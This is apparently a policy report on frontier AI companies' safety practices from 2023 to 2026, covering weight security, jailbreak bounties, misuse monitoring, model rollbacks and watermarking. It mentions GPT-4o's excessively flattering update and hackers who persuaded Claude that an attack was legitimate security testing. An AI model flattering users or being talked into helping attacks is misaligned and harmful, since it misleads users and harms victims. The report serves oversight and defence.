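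The law also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and system cards help outsiders check whether they do. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking this rule with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The group based its case partly on OpenAI's system card. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

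Incident reports depend on someone inside the company noticing a problem and speaking up. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an emergency system for harmful uses, a forum for general concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its safety policy. SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous channel and protects employees who report serious dangers. These protections matter more since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, whichever side is right in that dispute.

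By 2026 the better system cards contained far more than a list of a model's uses and limits. Google's reporting had improved by November 2025, when it published a card for Gemini 3 Pro at launch and a separate report on its tests for severe risks. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) says that the company treated the model as having reached its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that the tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Readers can debate such judgments only if a company publishes its reasoning, and even then they can't rerun most of the tests and must rely on a card the company wrote itself.

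The White House has moved towards outside checks. On 29 September 2026 AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

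An auditor could check the accuracy of what the companies report, a check that the 2023 responses lacked. But the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, it is unclear what the auditors will measure the companies against. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the EU code, are not among the six companies.

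### Telling the government first

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the methods that keep messages, payments and passwords secret. They did not publish the details. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop people using their models to develop new attacks.

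This is close to what the British government had recommended for dangerous information, with full details for the authorities and a general account for everyone else. It also gave officials time to act. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that unpublished discoveries about current cryptography led US officials to urge a faster move to newer methods, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

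Anthropic handled another set of results differently, publishing four papers on 30 November about lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of specialists, found that the attack did not break the relevant American standards but expected the attack to improve. Publishing these results let other cryptographers check them and prepare for stronger attacks, and was much less risky than revealing a weakness in systems already in use.

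A government that receives a report can also try to control what happens next. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' joint statement, dated 5 December, did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If she is right, secrecy helps only if people replace the weak systems before someone else finds the same flaws.

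The companies probably had no clear legal duty to report what they found. The incident rules in California and the EU mainly cover actual harm, stolen weights and models that escape control, while a flaw in encryption harms nobody until someone exploits it. The British government's definition of a near-miss might not have covered such a flaw either. The public therefore learned of the weaknesses because two companies chose to report them. It also has to take the word of those companies, and of the officials they told, that the danger is not immediate.

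## Security and the protection of model weights

Most of the safeguards in the 2023 responses work only while the developer controls access to its model. A company can filter requests, ban a user or withdraw a model from its own service, but it can't do any of this to a stolen copy on someone else's computers. The thief could also train the copy to stop refusing requests. Copying weights costs almost nothing compared with training a model, and because the developer keeps its own copy, it may not notice the theft.

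In a question that Amazon reproduced, the British government asked how companies protected their model weights and the algorithms, training data and other things used to make a model. Most of the answers were about ordinary corporate security.

### The government's eight practices

The UK Government recommended eight security practices. It said companies should check their suppliers, test their models against attacks and give products safe default settings. They should list their valuable assets, including weights, data and records of a model's dangerous abilities, and protect each in proportion to its value. They should monitor their systems, train staff to recognise threats and plan how to respond to a break-in. Finally, they should secure their buildings, screen employees and contractors according to their jobs, and make the board responsible for security.

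Only a few of these recommendations are specific to AI, such as investigating any drop in a model's performance, which may be a sign of tampering. The government did not say which attackers a company should be able to resist, or how few people should have access to the weights, so a company could follow all eight practices and still be an easy target for a foreign intelligence service.

### What the companies wrote about weights

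| Company | General security | Measures specific to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Screened staff, time-limited access to data centres, a second engineer to inspect new code | One sentence saying that its general security covers the weights of its Titan models |
| Anthropic | Recognised standards for secure software | Two people to authorise access to the systems that train, store and run models |
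| Google DeepMind | Google's infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring, a team for insider threats | Plans for stronger protection of weights with serious potential for misuse |
| Inflection | Limits on access to data and code | None disclosed |
| Meta | Computing environments secured according to a project's sensitivity | Access to unreleased frontier weights only for staff who need it, with monitoring for insider threats |
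| Microsoft | Security rules for every product, simulated attacks, checks on suppliers | Encryption "where applicable"; stricter controls for highly capable models |
| OpenAI | Outside audits and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in | No distribution of its most powerful models' weights beyond OpenAI and Microsoft |

Anthropic had the most specific idea, but described it in an earlier blog post, *Frontier Model Security* (2023). Its policy for the UK government, *Security controls including securing model weights*, is three short paragraphs that link to that post. Under the system described there, nobody has permanent access to the most important computers. An employee who needs access asks a colleague, gives a business reason and gets access for a limited time. One bribed or careless employee therefore can't easily take the weights alone. Anthropic argued that even a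 small laboratory could do this, but it was still introducing the system itself and gave no completion date.

Google DeepMind discussed model weights in its answer on capability scaling rather than its answer on security. It recognised that strong security is often essential for a model with dangerous abilities, because nobody can reverse the spread of stolen copies. In its answer on security, the company described Google's extensive general defences but did not say how many people could access the weights.

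The encryption Microsoft described protects stored and transmitted copies of the weights, but does much less against someone with legitimate access to the system that runs the model. It is also a fairly basic measure, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security later listed among the industry's best practices, along with controlling who can access the weights.

Amazon mentioned only the weights of its own models, a considerable omission for a company whose Bedrock service also offered models from Anthropic and other developers. Inflection declined to list all its measures for security reasons and said they were "competitive with the best standards in the field". It is sensible to keep the details secret, but Inflection could have said what kind of attacker it was prepared for without helping attackers. It usefully proposed that AI companies pool what they knew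 about persistent attackers.

OpenAI gave the clearest account of where its weights were. It said it kept them within two companies, which reduces the number of places to defend, although a thief needs to steal them from only one. OpenAI also cited a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, which is less relevant to weights than it sounds. In a SOC 2 audit, an independent accountant examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American accounting profession. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

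The company describes the system that the auditor examines and chooses the controls. If one control requires managers to review the list of people with access every three months, the auditor can check that the reviews took place. But the audit does not show that the controls would stop a skilled spy, and a reader needs the full report to know whether it covers the computers that hold the weights. OpenAI mentioned the audit while describing how it protected personal information. Customers and other interested parties could review its audit reports through an online portal, which was more than most of the companies offered.

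### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of security by the attackers each could stop. They identified 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

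| Level | Attackers that the developer can probably stop | Approximate scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
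| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels make it much easier to question a vague promise of "strong security". RAND did not think any developer could reach level 5 soon without help from governments. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first version of a detailed standard for that level, appeared only in May 2026.

Companies rarely say which of RAND's security levels they have reached. Google came closest to using RAND's scale in its 2025 safety framework, which recommended protecting future models at roughly levels 2 to 4, depending on their abilities. These recommendations do not describe Google's current security. METR found that the other companies also promise in their frameworks to strengthen protection as models become more dangerous.

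Outsiders have therefore had to estimate the companies' security levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker thought most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and noted that none of this was public. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter, puts them broadly at level 3. If that is right, they can resist organised criminals but not a determined state. Reviewers who scored companies on their White House commitments gave them an average of 17% for weight security.

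The question became more urgent in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind began to say that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, pointed out that to prevent this, the companies now had to block dangerous answers from their own services and stop extremists from stealing the weights. He doubted the companies' claims about both.

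Anthropic has published the most about how it protects model weights. Its level 3 standard, first applied in May 2025, is meant to protect them from attackers other than states. Anthropic said it requires two people to authorise access, restricts what software employees can run on their computers, controls changes to its systems and limits how quickly data can leave them. The last measure helps because the weights are so large. If they filled one terabyte and data could leave at only one megabyte a second, a full copy would take more than 11 days, giving the security team time to notice.

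Anthropic's standard covers less than RAND's level 3 because it excludes threats from sophisticated insiders. But a criminal or foreign government could pressure even a trustworthy employee, which is one reason for two-person approval.

All these claims would be more convincing if someone checked them. In a later report, RAND outlined four ways to enforce or encourage better security:

- The government could enforce standards for high-risk developers.
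- It could approve developers before federal agencies used their models.
- An industry body could certify companies.
- Companies could regulate themselves, with government help on standards and intelligence.

The second is close to Anthropic's July 2023 suggestion that governments require good security from the AI companies they buy from. It could work quickly because it needs no new regulator, but a company that did not want government business could ignore it.

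### Reported breaches and leaks

OpenAI had already been breached when it published its policies for the UK government. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. The company told its staff and board in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because its executives believed that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

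OpenAI's response six months later described its audits and penetration tests but did not mention the incident. The case illustrates why the British government wanted companies to report security breaches, since a company can be wrong about who attacked it and an intelligence agency may know more.

Microsoft, the only other company with the weights of OpenAI's most powerful models, also had security problems. In September 2023 the security firm Wiz reported that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data while publishing open-source material. Microsoft said that no customer data was exposed. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, an American government panel, reported on how Chinese hackers had read US officials' emails the previous year. It blamed a series of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft accepted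 responsibility. Neither report described a theft of weights, but both suggest that a long list of security measures is weak evidence that a company carries them out well.

In Google's best-known security case, a software engineer at the company, Linwei Ding, copied confidential files about the chips and data centres that Google used for AI. According to the US indictment, he did most of this between May 2022 and May 2023, before Google DeepMind told the British government about Google's dedicated team for insider threats. Google said it found the theft through an investigation and quickly referred it to law enforcement. Jones (2026) describes Ding's conviction in January 2026 as the first for AI-related economic espionage.

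More recent incidents have involved suppliers. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken names, email addresses and other details of some API customers from Mixpanel, a company that analysed its web traffic. In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model restricted because of its hacking ability, on the day the company announced it. They used access that Anthropic had given to a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its own systems were affected.

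The group used Mythos Preview but is not reported to have taken its weights. Anthropic could therefore cut off the group's access, whereas it could have done nothing about a stolen copy. But the restrictions on who could use the model failed for as long as the group had access, however well Anthropic protected the weights.

Protecting a model's weights does not prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own, usually weaker, model on the original model's answers. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this in breach of OpenAI's terms. Jones notes that the law on distillation is unsettled and that American companies would struggle to enforce their terms in China.

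### Meta and the case for open weights

In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. Meta released Llama 2 in July for almost anyone to download. In its response to the British government that October, the company promised to guard unreleased frontier weights as "core intellectual property" but did not mention the leak.

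Meta argued that openness makes AI safer because thousands of outside contributors can find and help correct faults. The UK Government recognised that open models have significant benefits for researchers, including those who work on safety, and that these benefits may sometimes outweigh the risks. But it warned that users can remove safeguards or add dangerous abilities.

Meta's argument is stronger for finding flaws than for fixing them. When volunteers fix a flaw in open-source software, most users want the update, but someone who wants an AI model to help with a crime will keep the flawed version. Meta's licence forbids such uses, but it is hard to enforce. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military purposes. Meta said the use was unauthorised and dismissed the importance of a single outdated model.

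In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that hostile states were good at espionage and could probably steal closed models anyway, so keeping weights secret would mainly deny them to everyone else. If developers are at RAND's level 3, he may well be right about the most capable states. But security at that level still keeps the weights from most criminals and terrorists, who could download an open model. His argument is therefore reasonable for a model whose main danger is use by a rival state, but weak for one that could help a small group make a biological weapon.

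The disagreement goes well beyond Meta. Soares, in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, approved of the government's section on security but wanted it to say outright that the world could not survive if developers kept releasing weights indefinitely. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published proposals for regulating open-weight models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, found his concerns about cyberattacks credible but warned that restrictions might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers from obtaining advanced abilities. It said open models are useful for analysing sensitive data, since an organisation can run one without sending the data to an outside company. It wanted rules based on what a model can do, whether or not its weights are open.

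Meta has moved towards withholding some of its model weights. It still released the weights of Llama 3 in 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, but its February 2025 safety framework described models that it would not release. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without publishing the weights, though it hoped to open later versions. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Meta among the companies that had published fuller safety frameworks, but found that these sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. Such audits matter more for Meta now that it has unpublished weights to protect.

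## Vulnerability reports and the policing of misuse

A company that keeps its model's weights secure can control who uses the model and how, but it still has to exercise that control. After a release, some users look for ways around the safeguards, and a few use the model to commit crimes. One of the nine areas covers how outsiders report faults to a company, and another covers how the company finds and stops misuse. Google DeepMind answered the two together, which makes sense because a researcher looking for a fault sends much the same requests as someone who hopes to exploit it.

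### Why a jailbreak differs from a software bug

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security flaws. A researcher reports a flaw privately and may publish the details after a delay, which gives the company a reason to fix the flaw quickly.

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model gives an answer its developer tried to prevent. The UK Government doubted that bounties would transfer easily to jailbreaks, partly because it is hard to say in advance what counts as one. People disagree about how violent a chatbot's stories may be, for example, whereas everyone agrees that a website shouldn't reveal other people's passwords. Publishing a jailbreak that nobody can fix mainly helps attackers, and it is often unclear how to fix one. There is usually no faulty line of code to correct, and a model trained to refuse one wording may still answer another.

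The government therefore recommended that companies accept a wide range of reports but be careful about who sees them. The reports could cover jailbreaks, leaks of private data, bias, models that act against their users' wishes (misalignment), and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Each company would explain publicly how to report a fault and how it decides whom to tell. If a fault would take a long time to fix, the company might tell the authorities and the organisations at risk but not the public.

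### What the companies offered in 2023

| Company | How outsiders could report faults | Reward | Jailbreaks and misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Existing security channels, extended to AI products | None mentioned | Mentioned only "new categories of safety risk" |
| Anthropic | None described | None mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind | Google's rewards programme, extended to AI | No amounts given | Named both as possible subjects for bounties |
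| Inflection | A closed trial for invited researchers | No amounts given | Included new kinds of prompt attack |
| Meta | Four channels for Llama 2; feedback tools in its products | None mentioned | A separate channel for risky output |
| Microsoft | A central security team; a new bounty for AI in Bing | Up to $15,000 | Severity ratings for AI flaws, but no mention of jailbreaks |
| OpenAI | A bounty run with the company Bugcrowd | $200 to $20,000 | Security flaws only |

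Matthew Gray, who contributed to So8res's post, asked whether it mattered that one company's maximum bounty was $15,000 and another's was $20,000. The difference probably mattered much less than what the bounties covered. OpenAI's rules excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they were not separate bugs that the company could fix directly. The government's reasoning was similar. The White House commitments, as Meta quoted them, also allowed this exclusion, because a company could either reward reports of weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour or add its AI systems to an existing bounty.

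Google DeepMind's policy sounded more generous, but it suggested a broader bounty programme than Google offered. Google DeepMind wrote that bounties could help uncover misaligned behaviour, new jailbreaks and cases where a model helps someone build a biological weapon, and then that Google had extended its own programme to AI. The rules Google published that same week excluded jailbreaks that affected only the user's own session, and sent people to a feedback channel instead.

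Inflection had the best answer on scope, since its trial already covered weaknesses in the model itself. It also complained that companies disagreed about what counted as a vulnerability and how serious each kind was, and wanted a common standard. Microsoft's severity ratings were a step towards one. Its AI bounty was much smaller than the $250,000 it offered for some flaws in its other products.

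The government had asked how quickly companies dealt with reports, but none of them gave a time in its answer. Amazon promised only to investigate reports "quickly". Speed mattered less for Llama 2, because Meta could not recall the model after releasing it.

### Protection for researchers

Someone who tests a model's safeguards without permission may lose their account and could, in principle, be sued. The government recommended a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people for reporting flaws. But it made this recommendation in its section on security, not the one on vulnerability reports, and no company offered such protection in its answer on vulnerabilities.

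Google DeepMind welcomed reports of new jailbreaks in its response, but it also cited a policy that bans attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters". Nobody can find a jailbreak without making such an attempt. Inflection had automatic alarms for "systematic efforts to undermine our model safety protocols", a description that also fits the routine work of safety researchers.

In March 2024, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise is probably more useful day to day, because a company can close an account in seconds and rarely sues anyone. Longpre and colleagues also argued that companies' own access programmes are a poor substitute for these promises, since the company chooses who takes part.

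### Warnings between developers

Anthropic's answer described only the plan for developers to warn each other about risks. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so these warnings are useful, but the plan gives outsiders no way to report a vulnerability.

OpenAI, which had started the Frontier Model Forum's working group on such warnings, wanted the process to cover weapons, self-replication, deception and manipulation, and to include sharing test results as well as conclusions. Anthropic wrote on 5 October that it was "piloting" the process with other developers, but three weeks later Google DeepMind and Microsoft wrote that members were still working out its scope. An informal trial may have come first, because Google DeepMind also said that some members had already found worrying capabilities in one security field and might use them as a case study.

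The plan led to an agreement among members of the forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, such as weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so it is doubtful whether information about a mildly deceptive model would qualify. OpenAI had also hoped to include "other AI labs", but only members of the forum signed. Outsiders can't easily tell how often the companies use the agreement.

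### Bounties in 2026

OpenAI now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for reports of exceptional critical security flaws, more than eight times its 2023 maximum (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

In March 2026 OpenAI also opened a public bounty for safety problems. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* pays nothing for a jailbreak that only makes the model rude or produces information that anyone could find with a search engine. Problems outside the listed categories may qualify if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". So OpenAI still prefers to pay for faults that it knows how to fix. This is understandable, but it may most need to hear about faults that have no known fix.

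OpenAI deals with some of these in private campaigns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that made GPT-5 answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the test to five questions, which the prompt had to make the model answer in a new conversation without triggering moderation. OpenAI has since made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000, according to its *Bio Bug Bounty*.

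Requiring all five answers makes it clear what counts as a success, because a prompt either gets them all or it doesn't. The requirement helps less with fixing jailbreaks. The April 2026 round also gave the full prize only to the first success, so anyone with a second, different jailbreak had less reason to report it, although OpenAI would need to know about both.

Anthropic now runs two private bounties, one for model safety and one for security, and has a public form for security flaws. Ordinary users can also email it about jailbreaks, and together these are a big improvement on its 2023 answer. Google opened a separate AI bounty in October 2025, with rewards of up to $30,000, but excluded jailbreaks and alignment problems. It argued that these need long-term work on the whole model and that the feedback tools in its products collect more useful details. Google DeepMind suggested paying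 for such reports in 2023, but Google's main AI bounty still doesn't cover them.

AI has also made bounties harder to run. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes a freeze in that programme and a flood of badly researched reports written with AI. A person can now produce a plausible report in minutes, but an engineer may need hours to find out that it is wrong. A contest with fixed targets avoids some of this work. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models, with a new focus on AI agents.

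### Finding and stopping misuse

The government advised companies to use several layers of safeguards against misuse. A company watches for suspicious patterns and filters both users' requests and the model's answers. If someone keeps setting off the filters, the company can warn them, slow them down or ban them, and they can appeal. Identity checks stop banned users from opening another account, and the strictest checks apply to the most dangerous kinds of access. If these measures fail, the company withdraws the model or goes back to an earlier version. Throughout, the company checks whether its safeguards harm ordinary users, for example by blocking someone seeking support for self-harm.

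Amazon described its filters in the most detail. Software on its Bedrock service labeled each prompt and answer with a type of harm and a confidence level, blocked those that broke the rules, and looked for repeated violations. Amazon could then ask the customer for an explanation or suspend access. No human read the conversations, and Bedrock did not store them. Microsoft kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days, but let approved customers turn off its abuse monitoring.

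Both policies protect privacy, which the government also cared about, but the government had warned that investigating severe misuse might require records from several months earlier. If a Bedrock customer had spent half a year planning a cyberattack, Amazon's investigators would have had the filters' scores but not the conversations. Anthropic and other outside developers with models on Bedrock would have received anonymous totals at most.

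Anthropic's one-paragraph *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes how the company tracked violations by each user, took automatic action above certain thresholds, sent difficult cases to human reviewers and regularly audited its filters. Anthropic also promised to tell governments or other developers about serious violations. The promise mentions only violations "occurring on other platforms", though the company presumably meant to include its own. Inflection had staff on call around the clock with the authority to block users, and was trying out language models as a way to spot misuse.

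OpenAI wrote in general terms about investigating abuse and said it was reducing its response time, but did not say what that time was. The government had asked every company for its response time and for how it measured whether its monitoring worked. No company gave a figure for either in its answer on misuse, and none described identity checks there. The closest measure was Microsoft's requirement that customers apply before they could turn off monitoring.

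Google DeepMind had teams watching social media and the news for signs of new threats. This can reveal a popular jailbreak, but not a criminal who keeps quiet. The company then discussed AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and reported that more than a million people had used the AlphaFold database, "potentially saving the research world trillions of dollars". Gray objected that monitoring should mean checking whether anyone was designing proteins that could hurt people, and that Google DeepMind had changed the subject from risks to benefits. He is right, because the number of users does not show what any of them were doing, although the benefits are relevant to whether to release AlphaFold at all.

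Companies have since built better filters and measured some of the side effects. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters trained on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The filters cut the success rate of a large set of artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate for a sample of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but needed about 24% more computing power. The government had wanted this kind of measurement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) still called such safeguards "nascent" and listed their known limitations.

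A company can also restrict one ability without banning anyone. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that the company then added a way to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, lists trust-based access among the safeguards against misuse. The 2023 responses had hardly mentioned this measure.

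### What the threat reports show

The government also wanted companies to publish information about misuse. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported that they had closed accounts used by five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published similar reports since.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few. The hackers had persuaded Claude that they were doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the victims and contacted the authorities.

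These cases show that monitoring can catch serious attackers but may catch them late. The reports help other companies look for the same methods. They can't show how much misuse a company missed, and a company with poor monitoring might have little to report.

The totals are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. But Anthropic can ban people for breaking any of its terms, including its rule on which countries may use Claude. Someone in an unsupported country who wants homework help may therefore count the same as someone planning a cyberattack. Separate totals for each type of violation would be much more useful.

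### Withdrawing a model

The government recommended that companies decide in advance who could approve a model's withdrawal, what misuse would justify it and how quickly it should happen. It also suggested practice runs. Reviewers found in 2023 that no company met these recommendations. Google DeepMind had mentioned rollbacks, but only as something it might need for riskier models in future.

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The updated version praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The restoration took about 24 hours.

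That is fairly quick, but OpenAI had missed a warning. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its other tests looked good and users in a trial liked it. It had no specific test for flattery. It had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have made the problem worse. Meta had told the British government that it would use similar feedback to make its models safer. Ratings can help with that, but people also give a thumbs-up to a model that tells them what they want to hear.

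The rollback addressed a fault in the model rather than misuse, and OpenAI had a recent version to return to. Withdrawing a model is more disruptive. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, for commercial rather than safety reasons, so many users complained that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days. The government's suggestion to warn users that a model might be withdrawn was wise.

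### Mythos Preview and the export controls

A company can avoid some withdrawals by limiting who gets a model. The government had suggested offering models with high potential for misuse only to verified users in established businesses, charities and universities. Anthropic did something very similar in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

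Anthropic also had a commercial interest in making the model sound powerful, so outside evidence matters. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that the model was much better in practice at finding them. The first result alone justifies some caution, since criminals can exploit flaws that others have already found.

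Unauthorised users got past the restriction early on through a contractor's access. Checking an organisation's identity does not guarantee that only the right people there will use the model. The defenders have also struggled to keep up. In November 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported that, by the security firm VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public list, software maintainers had fixed 217 and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to them. Some of those fixes may just take time, but a head start is worth much less if most of the flaws are still open when other people get similar tools.

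Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw both it and Mythos 5 for 19 days.

So a company can withdraw a leading model at short notice, at least when it has kept the weights. But in June 2026 a government made the decision, under an export control law, whereas the British government had imagined a company withdrawing its own model after serious misuse, under rules the company had written beforehand. Anthropic's internal rules about who may approve a withdrawal would have made little difference, although practice runs and a warning to customers would have been just as useful as in a voluntary withdrawal.

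## Watermarks and other labels for AI-generated material

A developer loses control of an essay or a picture once someone copies it elsewhere, but it can try to make the material recognisable as AI-generated. The UK Government listed three practices for this. Companies should "research" ways of identifying AI-generated content, "explore" watermarks that survive alteration, and "explore" databases of what their models produce. These practices were so easy to meet that almost any answer complied, since a company could follow all three without labelling anything.

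The companies' promises in Washington covered sound and images but not text, and in 2023 the companies did much more about images than about text. Three years later, Anthropic and Google watermark their models' text and OpenAI is starting to, largely because of European law.

### What each kind of label can show

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to an image's pixels or a slight preference for certain words. A detector with the right key can find it. A match is good evidence that a particular company's model handled the material, but the model may not have been the author. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that an essay Claude only proofread or translated can also carry the mark. You can conclude very little from a missing watermark, since the text may come from another company's model or someone may have removed the mark.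 Someone who learns the pattern could also forge it.

Signed metadata is information attached to a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded in 2021 with Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel and Truepic. When someone makes an image, the software writes a statement, called a manifest, of where the image came from and binds it to the file with a cryptographic signature. Anyone can then check who signed the manifest and whether the image has changed since. A manifest gives more detail than a watermark, but it's easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without the manifest, and text pasted from a chat window has no file to hold one.

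A company can keep a database of what its model produced and compare suspicious material against it. The UK government suggested storing a hash, a short string calculated from the content, instead of the content itself. An ordinary hash changes completely after even a small edit, such as a deleted comma, so Google DeepMind was looking at perceptual hashes, which stay similar when an image changes slightly. A match shows that the model produced the item, if the company's records can be trusted. The government also suggested recording only outputs flagged as important, but then the lack of a match would be weak evidence that the model didn't produce the item.

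A classifier is a model trained to tell AI output from human work. It can be used even when developers don't label their output or cooperate in any other way, but it can only estimate whether material is AI-generated. OpenAI withdrew its own text classifier in 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy", according to Information Age. Google DeepMind reported 98.6% accuracy for a classifier that recognised speech from its AudioLM model. If that classifier erred equally often on genuine and AI-generated speech, it would wrongly flag about 14 of every 1,000 genuine recordings.

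### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and picks one partly at random. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in January 2023, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before each choice, and the model picks the green ones more often. The division changes at every step, so a reader sees nothing odd.

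The detector has the key and counts the green words. Suppose that a share *g* of the vocabulary is green. A person who has never seen the list will use about *gT* green words in a text of *T* words, and the detector measures how far the real count is from that:

z = (green count − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

If half the vocabulary is green, a human writer would use about 100 green words in a 200-word text. If the detector finds 130, z is 30 divided by 7.07, or about 4.2. About one human text in 75,000 would have a count that high by chance.

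A flag from the detector is strong evidence about a single suspicious essay, but weaker evidence in a large search. If someone scanned 10 million human texts, the detector would wrongly flag about 130 of them. If the collection also contained 100 watermarked texts and the detector caught them all, most of the flagged texts would still be written by humans.

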